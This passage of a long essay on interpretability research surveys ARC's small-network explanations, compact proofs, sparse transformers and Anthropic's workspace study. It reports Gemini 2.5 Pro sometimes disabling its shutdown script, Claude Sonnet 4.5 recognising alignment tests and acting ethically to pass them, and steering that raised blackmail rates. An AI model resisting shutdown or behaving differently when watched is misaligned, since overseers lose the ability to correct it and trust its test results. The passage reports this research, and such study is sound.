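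ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. This network shows one good way to do the task, but the trained network may do it differently. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones. ARC also did not work out how much error its rounding introduced.

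### An explanation as an estimate

ARC suspects that people have neglected such networks partly because of "lingering philosophical confusion" about what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. It proposes a definition: if training has optimised a network for some loss, an explanation of the network is a mechanistic estimate of that loss. (In practice ARC estimates accuracy, which is closely related.)

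A mechanistic estimate is a deduction from a network's structure that doesn't assume the network's behaviour on some inputs is typical of the rest. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network with about a million possible inputs, whose structure seems, on a rough analysis, to imply an average output of 0. Suppose the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would suggest that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, because nothing in the analysis connects the tested inputs to the others, so the estimate for the others stays at 0. If the network really does output 1 every time, ARC believes there must be a short structural reason, and the estimate should change only when someone supplies that reason.

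ARC wants such estimates because sampling is a poor way to study rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But a researcher who knows that the events are independent can use about 3 million samples in total to estimate the three probabilities separately, then multiply them.

One way to score an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because, by the usual formula for sampling error, 1,000 random sequences would typically give the 432-parameter network's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, and 100,000 to within 0.07. A mechanistic method has to match sampling's error on average over many noisy copies of the network, so it can't succeed by luck. ARC would regard meeting this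 standard as "a major research breakthrough".

The other way, *surprise accounting*, measures how much a person has to take on trust. Finding out which of two equally likely possibilities is true counts as one bit of surprise. For the 10-parameter network, ARC checked the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), then which of *a₀* and *a₁* was larger in four regions (4 bits). It also checked that they were equal to within one part in 2,048, or 2¹¹, in the other two (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. It considers 40 bits plausible for this network but does not calculate the amount of selection. In a much deeper network, a list of every region would contain far more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights, so it would not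 count as understanding even if every entry was correct.

| Parameters | Accuracy | How far ARC got | Accuracy of its handmade network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | full understanding; much cheaper than sampling | 100% |
| 32 | 98.5% | probably full understanding; roughly matches sampling | 99.99% |
| 432 | 95.3% | five neurons described; no adequate estimate | 99% |

This definition is an improvement because people can tell when they have failed to meet it. However, it is still partly vague, because it relies on the word "mechanistic", which ARC admits it can't formally define. The rest of the definition also needed fixing. An early version of the conjecture that mechanistic methods can match sampling let the estimator read an explanation of the network, and the explanation could just state the right answer. ARC now requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen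 questions about the network, so writing down one number in advance doesn't help. ARC presents this fix as the result of thinking about the definition rather than running an experiment.

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling on wide MLPs with random weights, both in theory and in tests. The method summarises the distribution of activations at one layer and uses the summary to predict the distribution at the next. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its methods for such networks. But random weights have none of the structure that training creates. ARC also expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because they reuse the same weights at every step.

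### Readers try the 432-parameter network

Some readers of ARC's announcement tried to interpret the 432-parameter network themselves. One of them found that he could predict the input neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 received from the previous step using only the largest number so far, the second-largest and how long ago the largest had appeared. His formula explained 99.2% of the variance, though closer to 95% on some subsets of the data. He only partly understood how the weights produced this pattern, had not examined most of the other neurons, and did not know how the network tracked the second-largest number's position. He acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

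Another reader, Martin Keane, tried to describe the whole network. Almost every ablation badly damaged its accuracy, so he could not set aside most of the neurons. He made more progress when he replaced all but the two largest numbers in each input with zeros, which raised accuracy to 100%. In these simpler sequences, the activations followed a spiral over time, and the output weights converted the position along the spiral into an answer. A smaller correction encoded whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

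Someone asked Keane whether he could use this to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He then worked out which neurons were active at each step. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so once he knew which were active, he could combine the remaining steps into a single table of weights. He needed a different table for each ordered pair of positions that the two largest numbers could occupy, which makes 90 tables for ten positions.

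This is impressive work, but neither reader had posted an estimate that meets ARC's standard. Keane's simplification also removes the hardest part to explain. The network makes no mistakes when the other eight numbers are zero, so its 4.7% error rate must depend on those numbers, and an account of the simplified case can't predict it.

### Proofs of accuracy

Another way to test an explanation is to see how much it helps to prove about the network. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters, more than any network in AlgZoo.

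Ordinary methods produced a simple explanation. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates. Removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position left average accuracy at about 99.9%, as expected if the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

The researchers then used the explanation to write programs that take a network's weights and return an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The most obvious program runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, which requires no understanding. A better explanation should allow a shorter calculation without weakening the guarantee much.

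| What the proof relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Splitting the network into its main paths and ignoring order | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Using more of the explanation to avoid checking cases | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower, so the explanation clearly helps. But the third guarantees only 70% accuracy for networks that are almost always right. A proof has to cover the worst case, so the researchers must assume that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues call these leftovers "structureless" errors. They look like noise and do little damage in practice, but the worst cases add up quickly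 when several parts are involved.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations that researchers obtained in other ways, with the guarantee measuring an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length measuring its simplicity. ARC's standard is more lenient about what an explanation leaves unexplained. Its methods often treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so small errors can partly cancel out. Unlike a proof, however, the resulting estimate can be wrong. Neither test requires there to be only one correct explanation.

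### Several explanations that all fit

People often expect a network to have one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This network is small enough for a computer to test every circuit in it.

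A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. The outputs are the same but the intermediate steps differ, so a researcher who wants to know those steps can't accept both descriptions as they stand.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies for finding an explanation. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its neurons. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm, look for neurons that represent its intermediate steps, and test the match by changing those neurons and checking that the output changes as it would in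 the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed perfectly, each in several different places.

More data on the network's behaviour would not help, because XOR has only four possible inputs. The candidate explanations had also passed the interventions that are supposed to distinguish a real explanation from a coincidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation good enough for predicting or controlling the network, adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. XOR is an extreme case because such a simple task puts few constraints on an explanation, but larger networks have related problems. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

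Some of these rival explanations may be the same one in different words, which would make the conflicts between them less serious. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent. ARC largely avoids the question. It produced two estimates for its 32-parameter network, which use different approximate symmetries and take different amounts of computation. It can score both without deciding which is *the* explanation.

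### Effort, standards and concepts

ARC's failure with the 432-parameter network supports only limited conclusions. The effort so far has been small compared with the work on sparse autoencoders, and readers were still making progress when they posted their results. More of the same work would probably produce a decent description of all 16 neurons. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers that find a maximum are about 19 times as large as this network, yet were much easier to describe because a single rule covers nearly everything they do.

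ARC's standard is also unusually high. Someone could know what every neuron does and still be unable to calculate the error rate with as little compute as sampling needs to measure it. If good fits and informative ablations were enough, as they mostly were for the modular-addition circuit, a thorough description of the 16 neurons would likely count as a success. The standard doesn't test human understanding. ARC expects that its explanations may be as long as the network and just as hard to read, so an algorithm could pass while leaving everyone as puzzled as before.

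The failure is fairly weak evidence that people can't understand small networks, in the ordinary sense of "understand". It is stronger evidence that current methods can't account for a network's mistakes, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to rule out rare failures.

The failure is also only partly conceptual. Someone who accepts ARC's test knows what would count as success on the 432-parameter network but lacks a method for achieving it. The confusion is mostly about whether to accept the test. A researcher could reasonably call the maximum-finding transformers explained because of the ablation, or only partly explained because the proof that takes less compute guarantees 70%. Running those networks again wouldn't settle which is right. If many experiments were enough to clear up such questions, it should happen first with tiny networks, because researchers can record every activation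 and try every ablation with very little compute.

Work on concrete problems has still helped ARC clarify its concepts. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC, speaking only for himself, reports that progress on specific estimation problems has brought "more philosophical clarity", which led to more technical progress. Most of those problems are mathematical, though ARC also tests its algorithms by experiment. He is much less satisfied with the work on identifying the structure that training creates and putting it in a form an estimator can use. He writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Good toy examples would be a huge win, in his view, but "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

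## Measuring progress without settled definitions

ARC wants to define what counts as an explanation before claiming to have one. Other researchers think interpretability can manage without definitions for now, provided it has good measurements. Thermometers are a precedent, since they were useful before anyone had clearly distinguished heat from temperature, and they helped people draw that distinction.

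Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants researchers to measure whether their methods solve practical problems. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants researchers to keep aiming for full understanding and to measure how close they are getting.

### Choosing a proxy task

In December 2025, after its disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now starts with a "North Star", a stepping stone towards making artificial general intelligence go well. The systems that matter most don't exist yet, so the team also picks a proxy task that it can measure on current models. A proxy is good enough if success on it would make the team more confident that it had made progress towards the North Star.

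Suppose the long-term aim is to identify hidden goals in future AI systems. As a proxy task, one group can train a model to have a secret goal, and another group, which doesn't know the goal, can try to discover it. Because the first group knows which goal it trained into the model, it can check whether the second group's answer is right.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

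The team still allows some open-ended exploration, but it aims to find out within about two weeks whether the exploration is working, and then asks for a prediction that doesn't depend on interpretability's own vocabulary. Saying that a latent seems to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence compared with showing that adding a certain direction to the activations makes the model blackmail people more often. Researchers can then avoid the dispute about features, since the prediction is equally testable whether or not the direction is a feature.

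### The alignment test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed

The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and unexpectedly measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. According to the team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly suppressed this awareness with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations as it runs. To make one, they can take a pair of prompts that differ in the relevant respect and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's. If *v* is the resulting direction and α sets the strength, the intervention is:

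new h = h − αv

Subtracting the vector raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Partial understanding was useful here. Anthropic learned that it couldn't take the 0% at face value, even though it didn't know how the model recognised tests and had no definition of a feature.

But the model's true rate of misalignment could be higher than 8%, because the suppression was only partial. It could also be lower, because subtracting a vector can have side effects, and some of the bad behaviour might come from the intervention. Google DeepMind's team says that telling these two possibilities apart is a core difficulty in such work.

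Lindsey's team found that several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but didn't lead to any blackmail. Perhaps these vectors removed only the talk about testing, not the awareness. Or perhaps they removed the awareness too, and the vector that did lead to blackmail had some additional effect. To decide between these explanations, researchers need a clearer idea of what evaluation awareness is, apart from what the model says about it.

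Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. He supervised a project, led by Christina Lu, that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to be an "assistant vector". They could then ask whether fixing it at a high value makes a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from a proxy task.

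This partly supports the optimistic view, because exploration turned a vague question into a testable one. But the new question is much narrower, and someone could answer it fully and still wonder what the Assistant is. Google DeepMind's team also attributes the success of Lindsey's group partly to good taste and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

### Stronger metrics in turn

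Gao wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the post that argues for going ahead without a watertight definition of full understanding. To measure progress, he proposes two kinds of test:

- *Feature quality.* Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active and use it to simulate the feature's activations. They then put the simulated activations into the model in place of the real ones. If the explanation is right, the model should work as well as before.
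- *Circuit faithfulness.* Researchers use a method called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the difference shouldn't matter. Again, the model's performance shouldn't suffer.

According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics people can think of, so researchers have to start with weaker metrics and move to stronger ones as their techniques improve. He also thinks the field should value rigour more, because otherwise nobody will want to publish a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones but passes a harder test.

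This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the lack of a definition is holding the field back now, because researchers who score zero on existing tests don't urgently need a better account of what a perfect score would mean.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao's main example of progress is his team's work on transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

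The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the network at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

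The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

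Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a simple list has an average of 1/10 = 0.1 and a nested list has 2/10 = 0.2, so the threshold separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 2/40 = 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close it with one bracket.

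The real model made this mistake on long lists. Gao and colleagues also caused an error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability made the mistake on long lists too, even though they had found the weakness by studying a sparse model. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that Gao and colleagues understood something, because their explanation predicted failures on inputs they hadn't used to develop it.

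Gao compares these circuits with one that other researchers found in 2022 for identifying indirect objects. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. Gao says half a dozen channels and neurons are now enough for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The new test was also slightly stricter, because its ablations used averages over all the training data instead of only over examples of the task.

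The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Gao acknowledges. The earlier researchers were explaining an existing model, whereas his team trained new models to be easy to explain. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights simplifies the circuits but worsens the predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and predicts better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable dense ones.

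The researchers therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment, on colons and line breaks, had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

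Sparse training mostly avoids the question of what a feature is. Researchers train a network whose neurons make fairly good basic units, so they can go back to treating neurons that way. Some concepts are still spread over several neurons that also do other things, and Gao and colleagues say that "further conceptual progress may be necessary" to remove superposition completely.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. This required first defining what it means for a weight to be interpretable. The paper reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have their own explanations, but that this isn't true of dense models.

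### A workspace in language models

So far, these measurements have avoided the need to settle unclear concepts. A study from Anthropic, however, may have produced a new concept for describing large models. It draws on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a workspace shared by all these processes.

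In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a small set of representations in Claude supports both what the model can report and its flexible reasoning. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

They began by looking for representations that the model could put into words. Suppose somebody slightly changes the residual stream *h* at layer *L* and position *t*. This affects the stream after the final layer, both at *t* and at later positions *t′*. The researchers averaged this effect over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

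J_L = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_L(t)

The model's output weights, *W*, turn the final stream into a score for each token. If we ignore a rescaling step, the list *W J_L h* therefore shows which tokens an activation makes more likely, now or later, in an average context. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It gives every token its own direction at each layer.

Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that a few such directions can produce. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space typically accounts for less than 10% of the activation's variance.

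In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The top-scoring token in several layers was "orange", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers swapped one for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. When they replaced the "spider" component with an equally strong "ant" component, it answered 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

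Replacing "spider" took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer did, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the "8" direction.

In a further test, the researchers derived directions for concepts without using the J-lens. They then split each direction into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and exchanged each part separately:

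| Task | Variance inside the J-space | Success using that part | Success using the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item the model was told to think of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question with an unstated step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

The first task counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, while the second required the new answer to be the most likely output. The success rate on the second task fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space.

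Some abilities seem not to depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the length of a line appeared in the J-space when a question required it, but not when the model only had to decide where to break the line.

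### Does the borrowed term fit?

Anthropic asked several outside experts to comment and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, are enthusiastic about the parallel but also list differences. For example, the brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Information also enters the brain's workspace suddenly or not at all, and the first draft they saw didn't establish that this happens in Claude.

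At their suggestion, Anthropic's researchers ran more tests. When the evidence was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation. The theory therefore helped researchers find new experiments, even if Claude's workspace only loosely resembles the brain's.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for reporting and reasoning. A stronger one is that they form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that this stream also has the structure global workspace theory describes, which includes broadcasting information to separate specialised modules.

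Butlin and his co-authors find strong evidence for the weakest claim and suggestive evidence for a unified stream. They don't object to the term "global workspace", but they point out that Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that Claude has the specialized modules that global workspace theory describes. They also note that the J-lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so their influence isn't very surprising. And because the lens works with single tokens, it may miss a concept such as "sheepdog" and count several spellings of "dog" separately.

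Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. His team reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. In the test with unstated steps, replacing the final answer always worked better than replacing the intermediate concept, so the result didn't rule out the simpler explanation for Qwen. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy.

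The concept came only partly from the experiments. Baars had proposed the workspace decades earlier, and Nanda had already suspected that something like a working memory existed. A model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass probably has to store the 7 somewhere, and a consistent direction for it would be useful to many later computations.

The experiments added evidence that representations identified by whether the model can report them also matter for reasoning. Research on in-context learning, by contrast, showed that one name covered several abilities. Whatever people call the new grouping of representations, it will be a conceptual advance if it holds up in other models.

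But the experiments can't clear up every confusion that comes with the borrowed term. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness (the availability of information for reasoning and action) from phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). The J-space results bear directly only on access. Dehaene and Naccache expect the supposed further question about experience to fade once scientists understand access well enough. Butlin and his co-authors remain very uncertain about that question, and more successful swaps of "spider" and "ant" wouldn't settle the disagreement.

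### Success without understanding

One objection to both programmes is that researchers can do well on a metric without understanding neural networks any better. Google DeepMind's team raises this objection against its own approach. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss every carefully planned deception.

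The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a proxy could stop measuring progress towards the real goal, and to change the proxy when that happens. This is easier for some goals than others. People can often recognise harmful behaviour without a theory of it, so they can tell when a test for it has gone wrong. But to notice that a metric no longer measures how well they understand a network, they need some idea of what understanding is.

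Gao's plan to move to stronger metrics faces a similar difficulty. Causal scrubbing is clearly more demanding than ablating with averages, but many metrics can't be ranked this way. If one method finds smaller circuits and another finds neurons that are easier to describe, researchers have to decide which is closer to full understanding. Gao and colleagues admit that circuit size doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. They also warn that merging parts that seem redundant, as they occasionally did by hand, can make a circuit look simpler by hiding superposition.

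Proponents of both programmes can reply that a good explanation should predict something new. Google DeepMind's team counts such predictions as proxy tasks, and the bracket circuit meets this standard well. This requirement rules out explanations that are merely neat, but it can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions, such as the rival accounts of the XOR network.

### Will it work on the next model?

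Gao worries mainly that the pragmatic approach's solutions won't last. He compares the approach to fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until the program works again. Nobody can tell when such a fix will fail, because nobody knows why it worked. For instance, a steering vector that suppresses evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 might do little in a later model that represents tests differently. Gao thinks researchers who understood why a method worked would have at least some warning before it stopped working.

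Google DeepMind's team agrees that future models will differ in important ways, but concludes that, since nobody can study those models yet, trying methods on the most capable current ones is among the best ways to predict what will work later. The team is more sceptical about toy models and small language models, which it thinks are so unlike the most capable models that researchers may end up studying quirks of the smaller ones. It also sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete.

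Gao accepts that sparse training can't scale to the most capable models. He hopes small sparse models will reveal patterns that recur in larger ones and make the next model easier to interpret. The attack with long lists somewhat supports this hope, since it carried over from a sparse model to dense ones. But those dense models were no more capable than the sparse one.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. He also asks why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than other methods. He still wants people to pursue most of this research, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

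Another commenter defends the ambitious programme for a different reason. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector, they may teach it to hide what the detector looks for. A deeper understanding could help them correct the cause instead, and might be harder for the model to evade. This commenter considers a research agenda promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI systems. But Google DeepMind's team wants most of its work to pay off within about ten years, and particularly values work that pays off in two to five.

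## What separates the clarified cases from the stalled ones

No one will know for years whether the pragmatic or the ambitious programme was the better choice. The older cases are more useful for now because most of their results are known. This table compares them on the four questions that bear on the optimists' first premise, that experiment resolved past confusions.

| Case | What was unclear | Where the deciding idea came from | What decided the matter | Large models |
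|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | why one neuron responds to unrelated properties | mostly earlier mathematics | small networks and short calculations | good evidence for token directions in final layers, weak evidence elsewhere |
| Modular addition | what happens when test accuracy jumps | periodic patterns that researchers found in the network | the weights and ablations of a one-layer transformer | the measures are specific to small networks on this task |
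| Induction heads | what produces in-context learning | a distinction that researchers drew in advance, though only experiments showed that it mattered | ablations in 12 language models | the heads recur, but the claim about few-shot learning mostly failed |
| Saliency maps | what it means for a pixel to matter | statistical controls, then definitions and theorems | a few randomised networks exposed the problem and theorems divided it up | the tests work on large classifiers, but can't show that a map is right |
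| Disentangled representations | what makes one set of factors the right one | a theorem with a precursor from 1999 | the theorem | methods with extra information failed on a simple real device |
| Sparse autoencoders | what a feature is | no deciding idea so far | nothing so far | researchers have studied large models since 2024 |
| ARC's AlgZoo | what counts as a full explanation | thinking about the definition | nothing so far for the 432-parameter network | not yet relevant |

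The work on superposition, modular addition and induction heads clearly went better than the rest, but scale did not decide the outcome in any of the cases. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, and Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. Perhaps the researchers in the successful cases could check their answers against a known truth, had a precise hypothesis before they started, or were lucky enough to be studying small networks.

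### Knowing the right answer

Ground truth helped. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy data, so they could see what the network did with each one. Chanin and colleagues could recognise absorption because anyone can check which words start with S.

Disentanglement fits this explanation worst. Researchers knew the true factors behind every artificial image and used them in all their measures, but the field still stalled. They could tell that a model had done badly, but not what was missing.

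It also matters whether researchers know only the correct outputs or also the algorithm the network uses to produce them. Nanda and colleagues knew the answer to every sum, but they had no known algorithm to check their explanation against. ARC is in the same position with its 432-parameter network, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers, because anybody can work out the correct output but not how the network gets it.

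In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. Many neuroscientists believed that they mainly lacked data, and the simulation provided unlimited data. Jonas and Kording could record and alter each of the chip's 3,510 transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

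| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the games needed | the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and aren't specific to any game |
| Comparing a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightness levels | the examples had no direct connection with brightness |
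| Averaging activity over a region of the chip | rhythms that look like those in brains | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results | in Pitfall, that the accumulator also affects the registers |
| Summarising all the activity with six patterns | the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | how the chip processes information |

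The researchers disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The rest stopped only one or two games, so someone who didn't know how the chip worked might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

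Jonas and Kording could tell from the ground truth that the methods had failed, but having it didn't make the methods work. They write that disabling transistors would have been much more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that the researchers could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

Interpretability researchers are better placed in the first respect because they can choose a network's inputs freely. Repeated random tokens, for example, isolate copying in much the way Jonas and Kording recommend. Jonas and Kording also applied standard methods fairly naively to a few seconds of activity, so their results are only modest evidence that interpretability will fail, but stronger evidence that a field can collect perfect data, find plenty of real structure in it and still not understand the system.

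### Having a hypothesis first

Jonas and Kording's remark about adders suggests that the difference is whether researchers know what to look for. Researchers knew what would count as an example of computation in superposition, and they soon recognised a false one. They also partly knew what to look for in superposition itself, since most of the mathematics already existed.

Modular addition fits this explanation worst, because the idea came from patterns nobody had predicted. By contrast, disentanglement researchers started with the hypothesis that independent coordinates would be the real factors, and it was precise enough to build into a loss.

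A field can test clear hypotheses for decades without getting much clearer, as the psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell complained in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973). He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were using to explain them, such as whether people process information serially or in parallel. Psychologists hoped that every experiment would settle one such question and that the answers would add up. In Newell's view they didn't, and "clarity is never achieved".

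In one of his examples, people hear a different series of items in each ear. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the items in pairs. Donald Broadbent had attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears. After 18 years and hundreds of papers, psychologists were still proposing new explanations.

Newell's main diagnosis was that a person can do the same task by several methods, and experimenters often don't know which one they are measuring. Averaging over people who use different methods can produce a pattern that no individual shows. Suppose ten people each learn a fact all at once, each on a different one of ten trials. The group's average rises steadily by ten percentage points per trial, although nobody learned gradually.

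He also thought psychologists carried too little from one experiment to the next, usually just a verdict for one side or the other. He suggested three remedies: building models complete enough to perform the task, analysing one complex task (such as chess) in full, or writing a single program that performs many different experimental tasks. He still supported experiments and hoped the number of known phenomena would double within ten years, but he worried about how they would fit together.

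Whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza is the sort of opposition Newell had in mind. The dispute progressed when researchers found one description that covered both algorithms. The case also supports his remedies. The competing groups were all trying to explain how a whole network does a whole task, so they couldn't ignore one another's results for long. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders had less pressure to reconcile their findings, because one paper could report better reconstruction while another reported unstable latents, and both could be right.

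Networks are easier to study than people in one respect. A researcher who suspects that two networks use different methods can compare their neurons directly, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did.

### Size

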